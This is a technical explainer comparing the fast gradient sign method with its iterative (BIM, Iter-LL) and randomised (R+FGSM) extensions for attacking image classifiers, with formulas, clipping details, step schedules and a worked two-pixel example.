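# Iterative and randomised extensions of the fast gradient sign method: the Basic Iterative Method and R+FGSM compared

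## What does the fast gradient sign method do, and why might one step fail?

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. Their method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes one gradient and takes one step.

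Two later attacks extend the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) replaces its single step with many small ones, and R+FGSM takes a small random step before it. All three have the same limit on how much they can change each pixel, so any difference in how often they succeed comes from how they choose changes within that limit.

Neural networks' weakness to adversarial inputs had been public since 2013, but the first method for finding such inputs relied on a slow optimisation. FGSM followed in December 2014. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced BIM in July 2016 and showed that printed and photographed adversarial images still fooled a classifier. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced R+FGSM in May 2017. A month later, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to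 Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started the iterative attack from random points and called it projected gradient descent (PGD), the name most researchers now use. Much of the direct evidence on FGSM, BIM and R+FGSM comes from those years and concerns image classifiers that are now old.

### The attacker's problem

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class. Its loss, usually cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. After training has adjusted the model's weights to reduce the loss, an attacker changes the image to increase it, keeping the weights fixed.

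The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the most that any one pixel value may change, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Every pixel may change by the full amount at once. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to budgets of 16 or less, because people see changes of that size as faint noise, if they see them at all. The limit is a convenient proxy for whether an image looks the same to a person, and Tramèr and colleagues note that resisting this one kind of change is not an end goal for security.

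The attacker's knowledge of the target also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and applies it to the target, which it often fools.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and trains it on the attacked images with their correct labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists it among the three most resilient kinds of defence, though it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM images equal weight in the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this cut one network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, the network was tested against the same attack it had trained on, and resistance to one attack may not carry over to a stronger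 one.

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

where $L$ is the loss and the condition under the "max" says that no entry of $\delta$ may exceed ε in size. Adversarial training wraps a minimisation around this: find the weights for which the attacker's best result is as low as possible.

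In practice, every attack on a large network only approximates the solution to the inner problem, because finding a model's true accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network (*RobustBlack*, 2024). If an attack leaves a model 40% accurate, its true worst-case accuracy is 40% or lower, and how much lower depends on how good the attack was.

A step can also raise the loss without producing the wrong answer the attacker wants. Suppose a model with a thousand classes gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and every other class less. The answer is right, at a loss of 1.2. If the model instead gives the true class 0.45 and another class 0.5, the answer is wrong, at a loss of only 0.8. Raising the loss on an image generally helps the attacker, but Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that no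 particular rise guarantees a misclassification.

### One step along the gradient's sign

FGSM makes the problem easy by replacing the loss with a straight-line approximation. The gradient $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$ lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. Close to the original image,

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each pixel now contributes its own separate term, so the attacker can treat the pixels one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best move is to raise the pixel by the whole budget; where it is negative, to lower it by the whole budget. Either way the pixel adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the approximate loss. Put together, these moves are FGSM:

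$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

No other perturbation within the budget increases the approximate loss more than the FGSM perturbation. The method needs one pass of backpropagation, the routine that training already uses to compute gradients, and a clip to keep pixel values valid.

The predicted gain, $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, grows with the number of pixels, so tiny changes to each pixel can add up to a large effect. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. For an image with 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) whose gradients are all equally large, FGSM's predicted gain is about 55 times the change that random signs typically produce.

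For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds exactly the worst perturbation within the budget. The loss depends on the image only through one weighted sum of the pixels, and it always rises as that sum moves towards the wrong class, so the sign step increases the loss as much as the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 (about 64 out of 255), FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

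FGSM also worked well against deep networks, even though they are not linear. The 89.4% quoted above was for a maxout network, a deep design of the period, at the same budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. The paper's standard model already misclassified about 22% of clean images.

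That narrow range is odd if the loss is close to linear, because a budget of 32 should then raise the loss sixteen times as much as a budget of 2. The larger budget gained the attacker a few percentage points at most. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same plateau in their earlier paper. Accuracy under FGSM roughly halved at the smallest budgets, stayed about level up to 32, and then fell to almost zero at 128, where the noise also made the images unrecognisable to people.

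### Where the straight line goes wrong

A made-up loss with two pixels shows what can happen. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to the two pixels, with a budget of 1 for each, and let

$$L(u,v) = 2u + v - 3uv.$$

The original image is at (0,0), where the loss is 0 and the gradient is (2,1). Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels and moves to (1,1). The straight-line approximation predicts a loss of 3 there, but the actual loss is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, so the step has not increased it.

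The attacker could have chosen a far better perturbation by raising the first pixel and lowering the second. The loss is linear in $u$ for fixed $v$ and linear in $v$ for fixed $u$, so its maximum over the allowed square is at a corner. The loss is 0 at (1,1), 2 at (−1,1), −6 at (−1,−1) and 4 at (1,−1).

The step fails because of the term −3uv, which does not affect the gradient at the origin. The slope in the $v$ direction is 1 − 3u, which starts at 1, reaches zero when $u$ is one third, and is negative beyond that, so raising the second pixel then lowers the loss. Curvature here means that the gradient changes as the input moves. Halfway along FGSM's path, at (0.5, 0.5), the loss has risen to 0.75, but the second half of the step brings it back to its starting value. BIM is based on the idea of recomputing the gradient along the way, which would reveal the new sign.

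In this example, FGSM picks the best of the four corners when the budget is below one third. Above one third, it picks the wrong corner, and its error grows with the budget. A single step fails when it is long compared with the distance over which the gradient keeps its signs.

The loss of a real network can curve enough to make a single step fall well short. Tramèr and colleagues tested Step-LL, a single-step attack that pushes an image towards the class the model rates least likely. They ran it on 1,000 random images against a normally trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier. On average, the step reached only 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found within the same budget. The iterative attack may also have missed the true maximum, so the step's share of that maximum may be even lower.

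Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, checked the approximation more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave as a different linear function in each small region of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exactly where those regions begin and end along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did. Crossing regions makes the approximation worse only if their gradients differ, and the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

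Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM's success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur regard their own result as a refutation, and it does seem to rule out the strong version of the claim, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region. But they chose images that FGSM did fool, so the attack worked despite a poor linear approximation. FGSM only needs the loss to be high enough at the end of the step, and the loss doesn't have to change linearly along the way. FGSM's successes are therefore weak evidence that a network is close to linear, and a poor linear fit does not by itself mean that FGSM will fail.

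FGSM cannot find harmful perturbations in directions where its straight-line approximation predicts a falling loss. Mądry and colleagues found some of these, pointing against the original gradient, when they ran PGD from many random points. FGSM tries only one corner of the allowed region, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) likewise argues that a single step of fixed size leaves most of the possible attack points unexplored.

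*SORA* (2026), which deals with fast forms of adversarial training, also gives evidence of curvature. Accuracy under FGSM changed smoothly as small budgets grew, but it went both up and down. A gently curving loss would produce this pattern, much as the toy loss rises to 0.75 and then falls, whereas a jagged loss would be unlikely to give such a smooth curve. The weakness of the single step is now well known, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes in passing that FGSM underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability.

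### Counting successes

Papers measure an attack's effectiveness in several ways, and the numbers are not directly comparable. The error rate is the share of all attacked images that the model gets wrong, including those it got wrong before the attack. Accuracy under attack is 100% minus the error rate. The success rate usually counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

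If a model classifies 780 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack flips 390 of those to wrong answers while the 220 initial errors remain wrong, the attack's success rate is 50%. The model's error rate is 61% and its accuracy under attack is 39%. Against a weaker model that starts with 600 correct, the same 50% success rate gives an error rate of 70%.

Authors define "success rate" differently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) divides by all test inputs, so its "success rate" is really an error rate. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) also divide by all test inputs in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, where they complain that incompatible success criteria make comparisons across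 papers unreliable.

Subtracting accuracy after an attack from accuracy before it can underestimate the attack's success rate, because an attack sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one by accident. For this reason, success rates estimated from overall accuracies in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) were about 3 percentage points too low on average across 36 models and 19 attacks.

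In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer attacks by making adversarial images on one Inception v3, with a perturbation limit of 16, and trying them on a second Inception v3 trained from a different random start. They scored the results both on all the images and on only those that had fooled the first model.

| Attack | Second model wrong, all images | Second model wrong, only images that fooled the first model |
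|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52% | 56% |
| Iter-LL (iterative, towards the least likely class) | 32% | 13% |

FGSM transfers only about 1.6 times as well as Iter-LL by the first count, but more than four times as well by the second. Much of Iter-LL's 32% consists of images that the second model would have got wrong anyway.

Even when papers share a definition, their figures can be confused, because many ImageNet papers report two error rates. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the model's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the true class is not among its first five choices. Under white-box FGSM, again with a budget of 16, the first of those Inception models had a top-1 error of 65% and a top-5 error of 46%.

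## How does the Basic Iterative Method work, and what does clipping do?

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes a short step along the sign of the gradient, computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats. Kurakin and colleagues define it as

$$x^{adv}_0 = x, \qquad x^{adv}_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x^{adv}_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{adv}_N,\, y)\right)\right\}.$$

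Here α is the size of each step, N is the step number, and Clip replaces any pixel value outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed value. A single step with α = ε is the same as FGSM.

If no pixel's gradient changes sign between steps, and there are enough steps to use the whole budget, BIM's small steps add up to the FGSM perturbation. The two attacks therefore produce the same image on a linear classifier. Any advantage BIM has on a deep network must come from pixels whose gradients do change sign.

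### Two limits in one formula

For a pixel with original value $x_i$ and proposed new value $x'_i$, the clipped value is

$$\min\{255,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; x'_i\}\}.$$

The inner part raises a value that is too low, and the outer part lowers one that is too high. The terms $x_i-\epsilon$ and $x_i+\epsilon$ enforce the perturbation budget, so they depend on the original image. The terms 0 and 255 keep the result a valid 8-bit image and are the same for every pixel. With a budget of 16, a mid-grey pixel of 128 can range from 112 to 144. A nearly white pixel of 250 can fall by 16 but rise by only 5.

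At every step, the budget limits how far each pixel's value can be from its value in the original image. If it limited only the change from the previous step, twenty steps of 1 could change a pixel's value by 20.

Some descriptions of BIM include only one of the limits. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin and colleagues) defines Clip by the budget alone. So does *GENADA* (2026), which covers attacks on time-series classifiers, whose inputs may have no natural equivalent of 0 and 255. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) clips twice, first to the budget and then to the pixel range.

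The order of the two clips does not matter here. The original pixel value satisfies both limits, so the two ranges overlap, and clipping to one and then the other gives the nearest value in the overlap. Croce and Hein (2021), however, studied a budget on the sum of all pixel changes in *Mind the Box*. Applying that budget and then the pixel range does not generally give the nearest allowed image, and it keeps the attack from exploring part of the allowed region.

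### The original schedule

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so each step changes a pixel by one unit and the image keeps whole-number values. They set the number of steps to min(ε + 4, 1.25ε), which gives 5 steps for a budget ε of 4, 10 for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. For budgets above 16, the rule gives ε + 4 steps. This heuristic is meant to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

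This leaves little room for a pixel to change direction. A pixel that takes k steps the wrong way must undo them, so it needs ε + 2k steps to reach the opposite edge. It can take two wrong steps and still get there when ε is 16, one when ε is 8, and none when ε is 4. An attack can succeed without every pixel reaching an edge, but the reason for using BIM is that it lets pixels change direction.

### BIM on the two-pixel loss

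FGSM gained nothing on the made-up loss $L(u,v) = 2u + v - 3uv$ with a budget of 1 for each pixel, but BIM with steps of 0.25 does much better. The gradient at $(u,v)$ is $(2-3v,\; 1-3u)$.

| Step | Gradient before the step | Position after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.56 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.19 |
| 4 | (1.25, −1.25) | (1, 0) | 2 |
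| 5 | (2, −2) | (1, −0.25) | 2.5 |
| 6 | (2.75, −2) | (1, −0.5) | 3 |
| 7 | (3.5, −2) | (1, −0.75) | 3.5 |
| 8 | (4.25, −2) | (1, −1) | 4 |

The first two steps move in the same direction as FGSM. At the third step, the second component of the gradient is negative, so BIM starts to lower the second pixel while still raising the first.

Clipping first has an effect at the fifth step. The sign step gives (1.25, −0.25), and Clip returns the first pixel to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The attack then moves down the edge of the square to the best corner, where the loss is 4. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes movement along the boundary as typical of this kind of attack.

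Clipping also keeps the attack at (1, −1) once it gets there. The gradient at that point is (5, −2), so each later step pushes both pixels further outwards, and Clip puts them back where they were.

Recomputing the gradient helps because the straight-line approximation is much more accurate over short distances. For this loss, the gap between the predicted and actual change, before any clipping, is exactly three times the square of the step size. FGSM's step of 1 is off by 3, while a step of 0.25 is off by about 0.19. Halving the step size cuts the error per step to a quarter, so the total error is smaller even with twice as many steps. The same reasoning applies approximately to any smoothly curving loss.

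BIM is still a local search, and here the starting point happened to be good. The corner (−1, 1) has a loss of only 2, but the gradient there also pushes both pixels outwards. An attack that starts at (−0.5, 0.9) reaches that corner and stays there.

### Why the sign?

Each BIM step solves the same problem that FGSM solves once, but with α as the limit instead of the whole budget, so following the sign of the gradient is again the best choice. This remains true with clipping, because each pixel has its own limits. If a pixel has room to move by only 0.4, then moving it by 0.4 is best, regardless of how the other pixels change.

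The best step uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each pixel's change separately. Croce and Hein give the best steps for other budgets. If the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean (straight-line) length, the best step follows the gradient itself, so pixels with larger gradients change more. If it limits the sum of the sizes of the changes, the best step puts the whole change into the pixel with the largest gradient.

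Sign steps also make the step size easier to choose, which is why Mądry and colleagues used them. With the sign, α is the distance each pixel moves, whereas with the raw gradient that distance also depends on the size of the gradients, which varies between models and images. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), Yang, Chen and colleagues tuned both versions, searching step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for the sign and from 1 to 30,000 or more for the raw gradient.

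The drawback is that the sign discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) surveys several attempts to keep the sizes. Yang and colleagues tested whether the sizes matter, using a budget of 8 and an adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After seven steps, the model was 43.2% accurate under sign updates and 44.5% accurate under raw-gradient updates. Sign updates moved 86.9% of the pixels to the edge of the budget, and raw-gradient updates moved 59.1%.

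Yang and colleagues partly blame clipping. If the raw gradient pushes one pixel far past the edge and another just past it, clipping puts both on the edge, and the difference between them is lost before the next step. Their alternative keeps a running total that can exceed the budget, and clips only the copy that goes into the model. It left this model 42.9% accurate, only about a third of a percentage point lower than the sign did, with just 70.6% of pixels at the edge. So the sign isn't strictly necessary. On a few of the other models they tested, even the raw gradient narrowly beat the sign.

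### BIM and projected gradient descent

Projected gradient ascent is a standard way to maximise a function within a limited region. It takes a step along the gradient and then projects the result onto the region, meaning it replaces the result with the nearest point in the region. Mądry and colleagues described multi-step FGSM as "essentially" projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative of the loss, which is the same as ascent on the loss.

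*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows the connection in two steps. The first is that Clip is a projection, meaning that it moves an image to the nearest allowed image. The squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per pixel, and the allowed region gives each pixel its own separate range. Moving each out-of-range pixel to the nearer end of its range, as Clip does, therefore gives the nearest allowed image.

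The second concerns the sign. Write $g_i$ for the gradient at pixel $i$. When $g_i$ is not zero, $\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = g_i/|g_i|$, so

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\, g_i .$$

BIM is therefore projected gradient ascent in which every pixel has its own step size, α/|$g_i$|, recalculated at each step. This difference is why the qualifier "essentially" is needed, and it affects convergence. Ordinary gradient steps shrink with the gradient near a smooth peak, but sign steps keep their full length. Tao and colleagues note that sign steps can fail to converge even on simple convex problems.

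PGD, as researchers commonly use it, adds a random start to BIM. It begins at a random point within the budget but still clips relative to the original image. A random start can lead to a better maximum than BIM finds or to a worse one, as the start at (−0.5, 0.9) did.

Software libraries implement BIM and PGD as nearly the same attack. In IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, BIM is a special case of PGD with a per-pixel budget and no random start (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*). In CleverHans, another library, users can switch the random start on or off (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*). A result labelled "PGD" may therefore come from BIM, so the starting point is worth checking as well as the name.

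### Step size and step count

No pixel can change by more than the step size α multiplied by the number of steps. If this product is smaller than the budget ε, the attack cannot use the full budget. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes left perturbations well short of the budget the experiment was supposed to test. *GENADA* prevents this by requiring α to be at least ε divided by the number of steps.

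Some papers set α to exactly that minimum. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines iterative FGSM this way. No pixel can then move further than ε, so the method needs clipping only to the pixel range, not to the budget. But a pixel that changes direction even once can no longer reach either edge of the budget.

On the two-pixel loss, this version with four steps of 0.25 stops at (1, 0), where the loss is 2. Ten steps of 0.1 reach (1, −0.2), where the loss is 2.4. Even infinitely many tiny steps would raise the loss to only about 2.67, because the second pixel increases for the first third of its travel before it decreases. Kurakin and colleagues' rule would allow five steps of 0.25, giving a loss of 2.5, but it takes eight such steps to reach the best corner.

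Published schedules differ considerably in how far they allow the input to move. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 1, which the table converts to a scale of 0 to 255.

| Schedule | Budget | Step size | Steps | Greatest travel, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25 |
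| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 76.5 | 2.55 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |

Larger steps can move the input further for the same number of gradient computations, but they can overshoot. With a step of 1, BIM on the two-pixel loss goes from (0,0) to (1,1), where the gradient is (−1, −2), so it returns to (0,0). It alternates between these two points forever, and the loss is 0 at both. A step of 0.5 happens to reach the best corner in four steps.

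Overshooting also happens on a smaller scale whenever the best value for a pixel lies inside its range. Suppose the loss peaks when a pixel has changed by 0.3. Steps of 0.25 take the change to 0.25, then 0.5, then back to 0.25, and it keeps alternating between those two values, always within one step of the peak. Smaller steps would keep it closer to the peak, but it would need more of them to get there.

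Tao and colleagues blame constant step sizes for a drop in the success rate of iterative FGSM in a transfer attack, from 37.1% after two iterations to 15.5% after twenty. Oscillation may contribute, but the success rate was measured on a second model, so the drop doesn't show that the attack was getting worse on the first. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier suggested another explanation, that iterative attacks transfer poorly because they fit too closely to the model they use.

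In white-box tests, an intermediate fixed step size tends to work best. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared six sizes from ε to ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each over 150 iterations, and ε/10 worked best on average. Over that many iterations, even the smallest steps could add up to 2ε, twice the perturbation budget, so the result is weak evidence about attacks with only ten or twenty iterations.

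The number of iterations alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength, because more iterations don't necessarily make up for a poor step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss under a fixed step size levels off after a few iterations. Extremely small steps avoided the plateau but gave no better results. Successors to the Basic Iterative Method such as *WITCHcraft* (2019) vary the step size. *WITCHcraft* draws a random one for each pixel at every iteration, so that the attack does not easily stagnate or hop between two points.

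### Aiming at the least likely class

BIM pushes the image away from the true class and leaves open which wrong class the model will choose. On ImageNet this often produces dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore introduced a second iterative attack, Iter-LL, which aims at the class that the model considers least likely for the original image:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_{c}\; p(c \mid x).$$

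For a good classifier, this is usually something very unlike the true class, so a dog might become an aeroplane. The update is

$$x^{adv}_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x^{adv}_N - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{adv}_N,\, y_{LL})\right)\right\},$$

with the same starting point, step size and number of steps as BIM. The minus sign is there because the attack now lowers a loss, the one the model would have if $y_{LL}$ were the right answer. Lowering it raises the probability of that class. The target stays fixed throughout, and the attack never uses the true label. Step-LL is the version with a single step of size ε.

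Iter-LL has a clearer threshold for success than BIM. Once the target class has more than half of the probability, which means a loss below about 0.69, the model must choose it. Iter-LL fooled Inception v3 on more than 99% of images at a budget of 16, a higher share than BIM did, even though reaching this threshold seems harder than causing any mistake at all.

### What the extra steps cost

Each step of BIM or Iter-LL needs one gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, while BIM under the original schedule needs 5, 10 and 20 gradients per image for budgets of 4, 8 and 16. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images that Kurakin and colleagues used, BIM with a budget of 16 needs a million gradients, compared with 50,000 for FGSM. An attacker can process many images at once, but the steps for each image have to run in order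 because each gradient depends on the image produced by the previous step.

The difference matters most in adversarial training, which needs new adversarial images throughout. Nicolae and colleagues say FGSM is a popular choice there because it takes little compute.

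## What does the random first step in R+FGSM change?

BIM improves on FGSM by computing more gradients. R+FGSM still computes only one, but not at the original image. It first moves every pixel up or down at random, then computes the gradient at the new image and steps along its sign:

$$x' = x + \rho\,\mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\epsilon-\rho)\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\right).$$

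The term $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution for each pixel. Only the sign of each draw matters, so the first step moves each pixel up or down by ρ with equal probability. The step size ρ must be smaller than the budget ε. Tramèr and colleagues, who write α for ρ, set it to half the budget on ImageNet. With a budget of 16, each pixel therefore moves by 8 in a random direction and then by 8 in the direction of the gradient's sign.

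The random step does not use the model, so R+FGSM takes about as much computation as FGSM. Each pixel changes first by ρ and then by ε − ρ, so its total change is ε if both steps go in the same direction and less if they don't. Because the total never exceeds the budget ε, the attack only needs to clip pixels to their valid range.

Tramèr and colleagues designed the random step for models whose loss curves sharply close to the original image, where the gradient can poorly predict the loss elsewhere in the allowed region. They also added this step before Step-LL, the single-step attack towards the least likely class, to create R+Step-LL.

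### The price of a random step

On a linear loss, R+FGSM is worse than FGSM. The random step moves some pixels in directions that raise the loss and others in directions that lower it, so on average it gains nothing. The gradient step then gains only (ε − ρ)/ε of what FGSM would, which is half when ρ = ε/2. The random step helps only if the gradient at the new point gives a good enough direction to make up for the smaller gradient step.

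### Where each pixel ends up

With ρ = ε/2, R+FGSM changes each pixel twice by the same amount. The pixel ends up ε above or below its original value, at the edge of the budget, if the random sign and the gradient sign agree, and returns to its original value if they disagree. These are the only possible results unless the limits of the pixel range cut a change short.

For other values of ρ, a pixel can change in four ways, by ±ε where the signs agree and by ±(ε − 2ρ) where they disagree. For example, with a budget of 8 and a random step of 2, a pixel changes by 8 or 4 in either direction.

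If the random signs are independent of the gradient signs, the two agree on about half the values in the image. For an image with 3,072 values and ρ = ε/2, R+FGSM changes about 1,536 of them, typically give or take 28, while FGSM changes every value whose gradient is not zero. The Euclidean length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so halving the number of changed values multiplies the length by $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. On average, the perturbation is shortest when ρ is half the budget. If R+FGSM beats FGSM at the same budget, it therefore does so with less total change to the image.

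The random step and the gradient sign are exactly independent for a linear classifier, because its gradient signs are the same everywhere. On a curved loss, the random step can affect the gradient sign that follows. If the loss peaks near a pixel's original value, the gradient tends to push the pixel back after a random move in either direction, so more than half the pixels end up unchanged. Fewer than half end up unchanged if the loss has a dip there, since the gradient then tends to push the pixel further out.

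The pixel range complicates this for very dark and very bright pixels. Suppose the random step moves a black pixel (value 0) down by 8 and the gradient step moves it up by 8. If the software clips only at the end, the pixel returns to 0. If it also clips after the random step, the pixel ends at 8. The choice affects many pixels on MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues count over 80% of the pixels in an average image as fully black or fully white.

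### Four starts on the two-pixel loss

For the made-up loss $L(u,v) = 2u + v - 3uv$, with a budget of 1 for each pixel and ρ = 0.5, there are only four possible random starts, all equally likely.

| Random start | Loss at the start | Gradient at the start | Final position | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 1.25 | (3.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) | 4 |
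| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (0.5, 2.5) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −2.25 | (3.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The mean final loss for R+FGSM is 1.75, compared with 0 for FGSM. BIM with two steps of 0.5 reaches 2, but it needs two gradients. Its first step goes to (0.5, 0.5), so its path is the same as the first row of the table. In general, R+FGSM with ρ = ε/2 is two-step BIM with the first gradient step replaced by a random one, so comparing the two attacks shows whether the gradient at the original image gives a better first step than a random choice.

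The random step adds nothing to the loss on average here, since the four starting losses have a mean of 0. Part of the improvement over FGSM comes from taking a shorter gradient step. An FGSM step of 0.5 from the original image, which is half the budget, reaches a loss of 0.75. The remaining 1.0 of the improvement comes from computing the gradient at the random starting point instead of at the original image. In the two starts with $u = 0.5$, the first pixel has moved past one third, where the slope in the $v$ direction changes sign, so the gradient step lowers the second pixel instead of raising it.

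With a smaller random step of ρ = 0.25, the gradient has the same signs at all four starts as at the original image, and the mean final loss is only 0.56. With ρ = 0.4, the mean final loss is 1.92, slightly higher than with ρ = 0.5. The random step has to be long enough to reach a point where the gradient has different signs, but any extra length leaves less of the budget for the gradient step.

The two-pixel example exaggerates the role of luck because a quarter of its starts match the gradient's signs on both pixels and another quarter match on neither. With thousands of pixels, almost every random start matches on close to half of them, so such extreme starts almost never occur. Results can still vary between starts on a real network, but that variation has to come from the curvature of the loss.

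### One run or the best of several

Unlike FGSM, R+FGSM can give a different result on each run, so an attacker can run it several times and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. On the two-pixel loss, a single run has a 25% chance of finding the best corner, and four independent runs have a 68% chance. The mean best loss rises from 1.75 with one run to 2.56 with two and 3.30 with four.

Those extra runs require extra gradients. Two runs of R+FGSM use as many gradients as two-step BIM and do better on this loss, 2.56 against 2. But four steps of BIM at 0.5 reach the maximum of 4 every time, while four runs of R+FGSM miss it about a third of the time.

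The same distinction affects error rates. Suppose a model misclassifies the two-pixel input whenever the loss is above 1.5. One run of R+FGSM then succeeds half the time, but at least one of four runs succeeds 94% of the time. A test set consisting only of such inputs would give an error rate of about 50% if the tester counted a single run, or about 94% if the tester counted the best of four.

A 50% error rate from a single run does not show how much repeating the attack would raise it. If half the test inputs fail from every random start and the other half from none, four runs would still give 50%. To measure the effect of more runs, a tester has to attack the same inputs repeatedly and record which ones fail each time.

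### Other ways to start at random

In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used a different random start for adversarial training. Their method, FGSM-RS, starts each pixel at a uniformly random point within the budget, takes one gradient-sign step and clips the result to the budget. PGD usually starts the same way but takes many steps.

| Attack | Random start | Gradient steps | Clipping to the budget | Average gain on a linear loss, compared with FGSM |
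|---|---|---|---|---|
| R+FGSM | Each pixel moves by exactly ρ, up or down | One, of size ε − ρ | Not needed | 50% with ρ = ε/2 |
| FGSM-RS | Each pixel moves by a random amount between −ε and ε | One, of size α | Once, after the gradient step | 75% with α = ε, 86% with α = 1.25ε |
| PGD | Usually the same as FGSM-RS | Several, of size α | After every step | 100% if the steps add up to at least 2ε |

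The last column does not account for the limits of the pixel range. FGSM-RS keeps more of FGSM's gain because its gradient step can equal or exceed the whole budget. With α = ε, a pixel whose random start is in the same direction as the gradient step ends at the edge of the budget after clipping. A pixel that starts in the opposite direction ends somewhere between its original value and that edge. About half the pixels therefore finish at the edge, and the perturbation is about 0.82 times as long as FGSM's.

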